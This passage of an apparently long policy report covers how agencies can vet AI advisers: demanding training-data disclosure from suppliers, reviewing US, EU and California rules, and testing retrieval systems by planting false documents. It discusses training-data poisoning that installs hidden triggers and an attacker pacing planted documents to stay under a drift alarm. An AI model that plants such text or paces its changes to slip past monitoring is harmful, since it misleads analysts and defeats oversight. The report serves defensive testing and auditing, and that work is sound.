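A model's weights influence its wording even when it works from good documents. Li and colleagues quote a Russian outlet writing that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one writing that Russia "annexed" it. A model summarising a neutral report may use whichever verb appeared most often in its training data. No retrieved document contains the error, so checking the citations would not reveal it. An analyst can look for such choices by having the model summarise the same documents in English and in X's language,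 then comparing the verbs and omissions in the two versions.

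## What to require suppliers to disclose about training data

An agency can't inspect the training data of most models it buys, so it has to ask the supplier. Suppliers resist some questions, so the agency should use its bargaining power to get answers that would change what it does. The total size of the training data, for instance, matters very little, because a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would go through the same tests and run under the same restrictions as one trained on 20 trillion.

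### Facts that would change a decision

This ranking starts with the facts most likely to change whether an agency buys a model or how it uses it.

| Rank | Fact | What the agency might do differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parent models: earlier models that the supplier started from, or used to write training text | Reject the model, or run the tests it would run on the parent |
| 2 | Collection dates | Require a dated document for anything more recent |
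| 3 | Amount of text in each language | Restrict the languages in which the model may answer without documents |
| 4 | Source categories and main web domains | Add tests on subjects where one government's outlets supplied much of the text |
| 5 | Filtering methods, with test results | Do more testing of its own if the filters performed badly |
| 6 | Known compromises | Reject or delay the purchase if there is one |

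Suppliers should first disclose any parent models, because a model can inherit what its parent learned and the product's name may not reveal the connection. If a contractor offers the strait desk a model under its own brand but built it from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the agency should test it for Chinese government narratives just as it would test Qwen.

Languages rank above domains because a supplier can count them easily and the agency can act on the figures. Suppose only 0.01% of the training text is in country X's language, and X's state news service wrote a third of that. The agency could still use the model to translate X's press releases, but should not let it answer questions about X's navy from its weights.

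Known compromises come last because almost every supplier will report none. An admission would be decisive, but a denial tells the agency little.

### What US rules ask for

In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04, which requires agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, implements the memo. Vendors must supply basic documents with every language model. For riskier uses, they must also describe their work before and after training, their evaluations, the controls they offer customers, and any changes to another company's model.

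Four provisions in the letter and its model clause concern training data:

- Requests for bids should ask for a description of data provenance and governance.
- The contractor must document the data's characteristics "where reasonably knowable".
- It must give advance notice of material changes to training data sources, "to the extent known and disclosable", if they are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety.
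- A contractor that builds on another company's model must, on request, describe its own fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and how that is likely to affect the model.

The qualifiers give a reluctant supplier a lot of room to withhold information. Some of the labels are also misleading. Engineers often use "data card" to mean a description of a dataset, but the one this clause requires covers data handling, privacy and security. Under the heading "Pre- and post-training information", the department asks for system prompts, safety policies, adversarial tests and monitoring, but nothing about the training text. The letter also exempts national security systems, although it encourages officers to apply it to them where practicable. An adviser on the strait would probably be exempt.

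Intelligence agencies have their own directive, ICD 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It requires the intelligence community's chief data officer to set minimum standards for documenting the data used to train AI, including AI that agencies buy. The standards must cover at least synthetic data (generated by software), augmented data (altered copies of real examples) and imputed data (estimates that fill gaps). The directive also requires agencies to track each model's provenance throughout its life and enter it in a central registry.

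This is the most useful US provision for an intelligence buyer, but the directive orders the standards without containing them. A minimum limited to synthetic, augmented and imputed data would also leave out ordinary web pages, which are the main concern here. ODNI signed the directive in January 2025 and tied parts of it to a Biden administration memorandum on AI and national security, so an agency should confirm which parts still apply before relying on them in a contract.

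### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many US agencies buy through. It spent much of 2026 revising clause 552.239-7001, which sets conditions for language models. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), mainly covers government data, meaning what officials put into a model and what they get back. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares it with the draft that GSA put out for comment in June.

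| Provision | Version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No use of government data to train or improve other models | March and June | Government data only |
| Government ownership of prompts, files and answers, with deletion when the contract ends | March and June | Government data only |
| System cards, test methods and known biases, on request | March | The model; the list doesn't name training data |
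| No partisan judgments introduced through "training data selection" or other methods | June | Training data, but with no duty to disclose it |
| 30 days' notice of training changes made to comply with foreign law | June | The change, but not the data behind it |
| Seven days' notice of changes that worsen bias or truthfulness | March, June and final | The model's behaviour |
| Definition of a "fully open model" as one with public training data, among other things | Final | Training data, but only where the developer already publishes it |

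The March draft also lets the government request any other information it needs to evaluate the system's performance and risks. An official could use that to ask about training data. But by June, GSA had added that contractors need not disclose trade secrets, source code or model weights, and a supplier could claim that its list of sources is a trade secret.

GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that applies before formal rulemaking. It is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or completes that rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. No dates for the rulemaking were known in October, and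 on 27 November *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described it as yet to come.

The final clause drops most of the neutrality language, including the ban on embedding partisan judgments. A contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and test methods tied to the unbiased AI principles. None of the changes Will describes would require a supplier to list what it trained a model on.

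Contractors now have to pass the clause's duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to Will. If a contractor runs a model on an air-gapped network, the company that trained it may never handle any government data, so the duties might not reach the one company that knows what is in the training data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, telling GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for protecting officials' prompts, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know what the model was trained on.

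The other gap is in the seven-day notice, which applies when the model changes. If a supplier discovers that it trained an unchanged model on planted text two years earlier, the notice provision doesn't clearly cover that. An agency with fixed weights on a sealed network needs warning of such discoveries more than notice of changes, because its copy stays the same until staff replace it.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

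The European Union and California require companies to disclose more about training data than the US federal government does. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The template covers the kinds of data, the main public datasets, the latest collection date, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content.

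The strait desk could use that list to answer part of its question, but probably not the important part. A ranking across all languages will consist mostly of large sites in widely used languages, so a state news agency that dominates X's language may not make the top 10%. The template covers copyright and illegal content, but not the results of tests for planted text.

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the collection period, any cleaning, and whether they used synthetic data. The disclosures about the collection period and synthetic data are especially useful to an agency. But a developer can describe its sources in very general terms, and the law exempts systems made for national security that only federal bodies can use.

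Both laws serve the public and copyright holders, so neither gives an agency the right to ask follow-up questions. An agency should still read the published summaries before it writes to the supplier. It can then ask only for what they omit and compare the private answers with the public ones. If a supplier gives one collection date in its EU summary and another to the agency, the supplier needs to explain the difference.

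### Why "no known compromise" is weak assurance

In their May 2025 guidance, NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. They also advise buyers to track the training data of the earlier models a model was built from. The second recommendation is more useful, because a supplier that has never looked for compromised data can truthfully certify that it knows of none.

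The certificate's value depends on how well the supplier searched. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models contain planted text that could affect an agency's work. Suppose also that each supplier signs unless it finds such text, and that no supplier reports planted text that isn't there.

| Share of compromised models that suppliers detect | Certificates signed | Certified models that are compromised |
|---|---|---|
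| 0% (no search) | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) |
| 20% | 990 | 40 (4.0%) |
| 95% | 952 or 953 | 2 or 3 (about 0.3%) |

All the certificates have the same wording, so the buyer can't tell a careful supplier from one that did nothing.

Planted documents are also hard to find, even with a careful search. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 of them to install a trigger in the models they tested. If 250 are mixed into a billion documents, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.25% chance of including even one. For a 95% chance, the supplier would have to sample about 12 million documents, and someone would still have to recognise the planted one.

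The word "compromise" also leaves a lot out. A newspaper that reprints a government's script has not tampered with anyone's data, and neither has a supplier that collects the page, so the supplier could certify a model trained on thousands of such articles.

The agency can make the certificate more useful by requiring the supplier to describe its search. The supplier should state what it looked for, when, in which datasets, and how many planted test documents the search found. It should also promise to report later discoveries for as long as the agency uses the model. If a dataset came from someone else, the supplier should say whether it searched the data itself or accepted the curator's word.

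### The suppliers' objections

Industry groups explained their objections in August, when GSA's comment period closed. The fullest account is the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in lighter duties, but it identifies a real problem. Most contractors build products on models that other companies trained. They can document their own prompts and search systems, but they don't have the developer's training data, records of where that data came from or the results of the developer's internal tests. They may not learn that a developer has changed a model until the developer publishes release notes.

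Large developers also tend to offer non-negotiable standard terms, and according to the coalition they don't sign separate compliance statements for each customer's contract. A contractor could therefore be in breach because another company refused to answer. The coalition asked GSA to limit the duty to information the contractor possesses or controls.

That is fair to contractors, but on its own it would leave the agency without an answer. The coalition suggests a better alternative, in which GSA could negotiate terms with the main model developers and publish a list of those it accepts. A developer would then answer once for many agencies, and GSA has far more leverage than a contractor. Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power, and the warning also applies to a small country's cabinet office. Such a government might do better by joining its allies in a single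 request.

The coalition also suggested accepting documents that developers already have, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. These cover how a company manages security, so they may give some assurance that an intruder couldn't easily alter stored training data, but they don't show what was in the data when the company collected it.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A developer may have spent years learning which sources and filters produce a good model, and a competitor could learn the same from a detailed list. The trade group ACT (2026) welcomed GSA's clarification in June that companies keep their intellectual property in training data. But a company can own the data and still let a reviewer see it in confidence. Companies already show governments commercially sensitive material under confidentiality terms, and GSA's March draft contained such terms for the documents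 it requested.

If a developer names the sites and books it copied, copyright owners may use the list against it in court. A promise of confidentiality doesn't fully remove this risk, because a court may order the government to hand over its records. Reviewers can reduce the risk by keeping only the results they need, such as the number of documents from a particular country's state media, and leaving the full list with the developer.

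Detailed disclosure could also help attackers by showing them which small websites a developer is likely to collect again. This is a good reason not to publish a complete list of domains, but it does not justify withholding the list from a cleared reviewer. Nor does it justify hiding collection dates or the amount of text in each language, which would be of little use to an attacker.

The objection that disclosure is too burdensome is harder to judge. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that the June draft's burdens could discourage contractors from using AI. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Such a developer may have no contract with the seller and no reason to answer its questions. The agency can limit the burden by asking for a few facts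 that are the same for every customer. If nobody will answer, the agency has to treat the training data as unknown and rely on its own tests.

### Disclosure in tiers

These objections apply to some facts much more than others, so an agency can ask for different levels of disclosure. The supplier would publish the names of its parent models and the collection dates, languages and broad source categories of its training data. It would give the agency its filter tests, main domains and known incidents in confidence. The full data would stay on the supplier's premises, where a cleared official or an outside auditor could search it.

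Waight and colleagues found that much state-scripted text reaches training data through other sites that copy it, so the auditor should search for phrases as well as web addresses. For the strait desk, the auditor could take 200 distinctive sentences from the defence ministry's press releases and report how many training documents contain each one.

The searches would show the supplier what the agency is worried about. The agency could hide its interest in one country among similar searches for 20 others, or have a cleared auditor run the searches without showing the supplier. The agency should choose or at least approve the auditor, because an auditor that depends on the supplier for its next job has a reason to be lenient. An audit covers only the data that the supplier hands over, so the auditor should check the hashes against the records of the training run.

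### Banning models by country of origin

A government can avoid most of these questions by refusing models from certain countries. GSA's March draft allowed only American AI systems and prohibited any component made, developed or controlled by a non-US entity. In June GSA replaced this with a preference for models that meet several tests, such as having a developer incorporated in the United States and core parts that adversary governments don't control. Letson and colleagues point out that this gives contractors more flexibility but also more analysis to do.

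The final clause doesn't require contractors to pass down the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose training data and code must be published along with their weights. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which is sensible because weights alone don't reveal what a developer used in training.

Some members of Congress want stricter rules. In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in China and other adversary countries, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

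An official can apply a ban without understanding filters or datasets. A ban also addresses the risk that a government will order a company to change its model, which disclosure can't remove. For an adviser on military questions, that risk may be reason enough to exclude developers under a rival government's control.

But a ban is a poor substitute for knowing what is in the training data. American developers collect text from the same web as everyone else, and their models have shown some of the same slant. An American supplier could also have bought a poisoned dataset. Outside the United States and China, nearly all the leading models are foreign, so a strict ban would leave governments with very little to buy.

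Officials can't enforce a ban on Chinese models unless suppliers disclose which parent models they used. An American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under a new name, even though most of what the model learned came from its Chinese parent. The same problem arises when a company uses a Chinese model to write training text for a new one.

### Ten questions for a supplier

The agency should send these questions to the company that trained the model, and ask any contractor in between to answer them for the changes it made. It should set a deadline for replies, write the answers into the contract, and require suppliers to correct any that later prove wrong. "We don't know" is better than a refusal, because the agency then knows where to concentrate its own tests. But a developer that doesn't know its parent models or collection dates probably has poor records of everything else.

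Staff can check some answers before signing the contract. For example, they can ask the model about events before and after its stated cutoff date, or give it the first half of distinctive state-media sentences and see whether it completes them. An unacceptable answer to question 1, 7 or 8 should normally end the purchase. If any other answer is unacceptable, the agency might still use the model to summarise documents the agency supplies, but not to answer questions from its weights.

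| Question | Good answer | Weak answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models did you start from, or use to write training text? | Every parent and version, with its developer | The most recent parent only | Refuses to say whether there is one |
| 2. When did you collect the data? | First and last dates for each main source | One cutoff date for the whole model | No date, or one that simple tests contradict |
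| 3. How much came from each kind of source and in each language? | Percentages after filtering, including synthetic text | A list of sources and languages without amounts | "Publicly available data" |
| 4. Which domains supplied the most text in the languages we use? | A ranked list for each language, or a confidential search | One list for all languages together | Refuses even a confidential search |
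| 5. What did your filters remove, and how did you test them? | Methods, catch rates for fluent planted text, and the share of good text lost | Methods without results | "Industry-leading filters", with no details |
| 6. How would you know if someone altered the data before training? | A hash for every item, a signed log, and a check before each run | Hashes added only after the dataset was complete | No record of which data went into the model |
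| 7. What compromises do you know of, and how did you look? | A signed account of searches, findings and fixes, with a promise to report later discoveries | A signed "none known" | Refuses to sign, or conceals a published incident |
| 8. Has any government's law or request affected the training data or the answers? | Each rule or request, and what changed because of it | "We comply with all applicable laws" | Refuses to answer, or denies a known legal duty |
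| 9. What happens when you change the data or replace the model? | Advance notice, and 30 days to test the new model beside the old one | Release notes on the day of the change | Replaces the model without notice |
| 10. Who outside your company can check these answers? | A cleared reviewer or an auditor the agency approves, with access to search the data | An auditor's summary, with no access to the data or methods | Nobody |

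## Testing the whole system and withdrawing bad sources

The adviser can fail even if each control passes its own test. A false report might get through intake because its figures look plausible, rank highly because it matches the question, and influence the model's answer because it reads like a technical assessment. The most direct test is to build a copy of the adviser, plant documents the testers know to be false, and ask the questions those documents target.

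### Planting documents in a copy

The test copy of the adviser needs the same software, settings and index as the live one, on a network that can't send anything back. Testers should keep the list of planted documents where neither the search software nor the model can read it, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did with their ten. They can put half the documents through the normal intake procedure to test the whole chain, and add the other half straight to the index to see what happens when intake fails.

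If the test contained only falsehoods, an adviser that refused every question would get a perfect score. It therefore needs other items too:

| Test item | Good result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| False report that looks respectable | The answer omits it or presents it as disputed | The answer endorses it |
| True report from a source graded D, E or F | The answer mentions it, with its grade | The answer omits it |
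| Same question with nothing planted | The false claim doesn't appear | The false claim appears anyway |
| Question whose only source document the testers have removed | The adviser reports that it found nothing | It answers anyway or invents a citation |

The true reports can come from the archive, which will include some claims from low-graded sources that officers later confirmed. If an adviser endorses 2% of the false reports but omits 60% of these true ones, its filters are too strict. Some questions should also require facts from several documents. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) describes a small audit with ten questions about altered facts, ten controls and five questions that require synthesis.

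Control runs are easy to get wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, in which a programming error had put a corrupted passage into every run meant to be clean. With a clean control, the system gave the false answer 0.4% of the time with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The first passage caused the largest increase, which the earlier baseline had hidden.

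Testers also need a category for runs that produce no answer. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant and a test that asked it about 100 papers that were invented or missing from its collection. Qwen3.8 correctly declined to answer all 100 questions. But in some runs a model made about ten tool calls and then stopped without writing anything, which is neither a refusal nor a false answer.

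A low failure rate may only mean that the planted documents were unconvincing. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *SafeSearch* by keeping a test case only if a baseline system failed with the unreliable page and passed without it. They tested 17 models on 300 such cases, and the worst model failed 90.5% of the time. Because of this selection, the rates are useful for comparing systems but don't estimate how often users encounter such failures.

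### What to count

For each planted falsehood, testers should record whether the answer endorses it, whether the answer cites the planted document, and whether an analyst notices. A good answer may quote a false claim to reject it, so a mention alone doesn't count as an endorsement.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to AI agents that search repeatedly and write long reports, and counted only the reports that endorsed a false conclusion. One misleading document raised the share of such reports from 0% to 54.7%. Five models, including those behind most of the agents, had identified every misleading document used in the study as false when asked to check it. An agency that tested only whether its model could spot a false document could therefore miss a failure that occurred in more than half of the reports in this study.

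The agents endorsed the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when they saw the document before starting, 44.2% when they saw it during the research, and much more often when they saw it just before writing. The document's position in the search results made little difference, so moving a doubtful source down the list gives little protection if the agent still reads it. Instructions to verify evidence and a second agent that checked the report reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

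People may not catch what the software misses. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with research experience in language processing flagged 56.7% of the planted texts made by Zou and colleagues' method, but only 14.7% of those made by a newer method. They were rating how suspicious each document seemed, and an analyst reading a finished answer has fewer clues. An agency should therefore test its own analysts on a training network and record who opens the citation and questions the claim. If 30 of 300 planted falsehoods reach the answers and analysts catch 12, the other 18 get through, which is 6% of those planted. Testers should tell the analysts which claims were false as soon as the session ends, before anyone repeats them.

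### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose none of the 300 falsehoods reaches an answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%.

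Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If the adviser answers 5,000 questions a year for which somebody has planted a document, it would give 50 false answers. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 tests ask about 30 falsehoods in ten ways each, they may behave more like 30 tests, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to 9.5%. If they cover five kinds of falsehood equally, the bound for each kind is 4.9%.

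The bound applies only to the kinds of falsehood tested. Passing 300 tests with forged press releases gives no assurance about altered ship numbers. A model with a hidden trigger could also pass every test if no prompt contained the trigger.

Air University also notes that the same input can produce different outputs. Testers should ask each question several times and record a failure if the falsehood appears even once, but shouldn't count the repeats as extra tests. NSA and its partners call for verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model. An index may change every hour, so a practical compromise is to run a small fixed set of questions every night and run the full test whenever engineers change the model, the search software or the settings.

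### Measuring answers against ICD 203

An answer can be free of planted falsehoods and still describe its sources badly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for this at US intelligence agencies. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics and traceable to its sources. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, the directive came out of the reforms that followed the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

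Neither of the two student papers listed in Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* shows how to check an AI system against ICD 203. In a 2025 thesis, Andrew Keith compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek with a human research team at classifying the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with the team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. This tested historical judgment rather than sourcing, and a model isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the team. In the other paper, Captain Jonathan Nicholson favoured retrieval but wanted to pause wide deployment until researchers had solved the models' cost, data and security problems. The Pentagon has gone ahead without that pause.

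With ODNI's support, John Borek and Seth Marcotte came closer by rating Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's scale for analytic standards and comparing the results with human analysts' work. The models did poorly at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). They did best on clear argument, relevance and the analysis of alternatives. This combination could easily mislead a reader, because good argument can make an answer look better supported than it is.

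Newer models may do better, but an agency can avoid some of these weaknesses by having software copy each source's grade and descriptor from the database. It can then have reviewers score human and AI-assisted assessments on the same scale, without knowing which is which.

### Slow changes and sudden ones

Between full tests, engineers have to watch for changes in the adviser's performance. NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but it can fail in both directions. A feed that changes units, which is their own example of drift, could alter performance overnight, and a patient attacker can work gradually enough to avoid triggering an alarm.

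Suppose engineers ask the same 1,000 questions every week and the adviser normally gets 900 right. X then plants one document a week, and each one turns a right answer into a wrong one. An alarm that compares each score with the previous week's never sees a fall of more than one. Engineers can instead keep a running total of how far each score falls short of 900, less an allowance of 2 for ordinary variation:

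new total = max(0, old total + shortfall − 2)

The total is 1 in week 3, 3 in week 4 and 6 in week 5. It reaches 36 in week 10, which would trigger an alarm set at 30.

The alarm doesn't show whether the cause is drift or an attack, so someone has to examine the ten wrong answers. Errors spread across unrelated subjects suggest drift, while errors about X's navy that all rest on a few recent documents suggest planting. But an opponent who needs to change only one answer would never exceed the allowance. For questions as important as whether minelayers are about to sail, an analyst should review every change in the answer and the documents behind it.

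### Recalling a report

When a source proves false, the agency has to find everything that relied on it. US intelligence failed to do this before the Iraq war. A source connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had described mobile biological weapons facilities and seemed to confirm Curveball's story. In May 2002 the Pentagon's human intelligence service identified the source as a fabricator and issued a warning notice. But the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, later found that the service hadn't recalled the source's reports or attached the notice to them.

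Analysts therefore had to remember the notice and recognise which reports it concerned. The source's claims reached the national estimate of October 2002 and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech but did not realise that the material came from this source. The WMD Commission also found that the President's Daily Brief had included information from a known fabricator months after a notice about that source was issued. An AI adviser could repeat this mistake if the notice were stored only as a separate document in its index, because a search for "mobile laboratories" might return the report without the notice.

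The current US procedure is in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products*. Agencies may use only five terms for these notices:

- **Administrative revision** corrects something minor, such as a spelling mistake.
- **Substantive revision** changes the content without invalidating the report.
- **Administrative recall** withdraws a report for a technical, legal or policy reason, such as an incorrect classification.
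- **Substantive recall** withdraws it because of serious doubts about its accuracy, source or judgments.
- **FISA-compliance recall** withdraws it to comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

An agency that recalls a product must notify every original recipient, explain why and say what they should do. It must also be able to identify its own products that repeat or rely on the recalled one, and promptly tell their recipients. ODNI wants notices linked electronically to the originals where possible, and a central database of recalled products. ODNI's *Revision Recall* sets out a machine-readable format for the notices, so an adviser's software could use them to block a recalled report automatically. ODNI wrote the procedure for products that agencies send out, so an agency has to extend it to saved AI answers.

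### One source, 40 summaries and six briefings

Suppose an intercept shows that X's security service has controlled the harbour clerk since January. Officers lower his grade from B to E. He has filed nine reports since January. Forty AI summaries cite those reports, and six briefings used the summaries.

The software first blocks the nine reports from search and clears saved answers that used them. It then traces every later document that relied on them. The log has to list every passage the model read, because a summary can use a report without citing it. Staff might sort the results like this:

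| Affected items | How they depend on the clerk | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 22 summaries | Independent sources also support every claim | Regenerates them without his reports and issues substantive revisions |
| 13 summaries | At least one claim rests on him alone | Regenerates them, then revises or recalls each one depending on what survives |
| 5 summaries | Everything rests on him | Issues substantive recalls |
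| 4 written briefings | Their judgments about mines used the summaries | Has an analyst rewrite them and sends the new versions |
| 2 spoken briefings | Ministers heard the claim about mines | Sends the briefer back to correct it in person |

ODNI requires a separate notice for each product. Including the clerk's own reports, the total is 9 + 40 + 6 = 55 notices, which software can draft and an officer can approve. They go to everyone who received the originals, including the allied service, whose unnamed source may be the same clerk. The notices should cite only doubts about the source, because X would learn what the agency knows if a fuller explanation leaked.

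Software should build the list of recipients from access records, because people leave names out. When Britain's Secret Intelligence Service withdrew reports on Iraq's weapons in July 2003, it told most recipients but not the prime minister's office, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. The service also noted that the discredited chain of sources behind the reports did "not necessarily invalidate their contents". Likewise, the ships may still have had mines aboard even though the clerk was graded E.

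Other grades change too. Without the clerk's confirmation, the satellite company's report that both ships were at pier 4 drops from 1 to perhaps 3 until another source supports it.

The agency can't recall a decision a minister has already made, an ally's own assessment, anything a model has learned in training, or copies that are already public. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, recalled two assessments of the illnesses known as Havana syndrome. Officials had already declassified the findings for the public, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026). That February, the CIA (2026) retracted or revised 19 products and released redacted versions of three. An adviser searching the web could find one of those versions but not the news that it had been withdrawn.

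Agencies should remove recalled reports from the search index but keep a sealed copy. In a September 2020 notice, the FBI told recipients to "destroy all copies" of a report about China and the US election (quoted in Grassley, 2025). The notice also told them to cite the recall instead of the earlier version, according to the news site The Bureau. Agencies can follow the second instruction by replacing the report in the index with a short recall entry.

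The FBI (2025), under new leadership, reported that the original had survived in its case system. Its survival helped investigators examine whether headquarters had withdrawn it partly because it would contradict the director's testimony. Senator Mark Warner also contested the CIA's retractions, objecting in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that political appointees had recommended them. Since officials can use recalls to suppress inconvenient reports, the sealed record should show who ordered each recall and why, and an outside inspector should be able to read it.

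### When an AI summary returns as evidence

An agency can fully recall a bad source only if its records link every summary to the sources behind it, and ordinary office habits can break that link. Suppose an officer pastes two sentences from the AI adviser's summary of the clerk's report into a memo and files the memo under the officer's name. An analyst may then mistake the memo for independent confirmation of the report. When the agency later recalls the report, the memo stays in the index because no record links it to the clerk.

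The main safeguard is to store AI output separately and exclude it from searches by default. Each summary should also list the original sources behind the documents it used. The report and its summary then both list only the clerk, so software that counts original sources finds one source, however many documents repeat what he said. ODNI's rule that analysts should cite the most original source has the same effect if analysts apply it to AI summaries.

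Pasted text usually loses its label, so intake software can compare each new document with the log of the adviser's past answers and flag close matches. Because the software will miss a good paraphrase, the agency also needs a stricter rule that nobody may use a memo to raise another report's grade if the memo doesn't name the original source of the claim. Testers can check these safeguards by giving the copy of the adviser a few disguised AI summaries and counting how often it reports two sources where there is only one.
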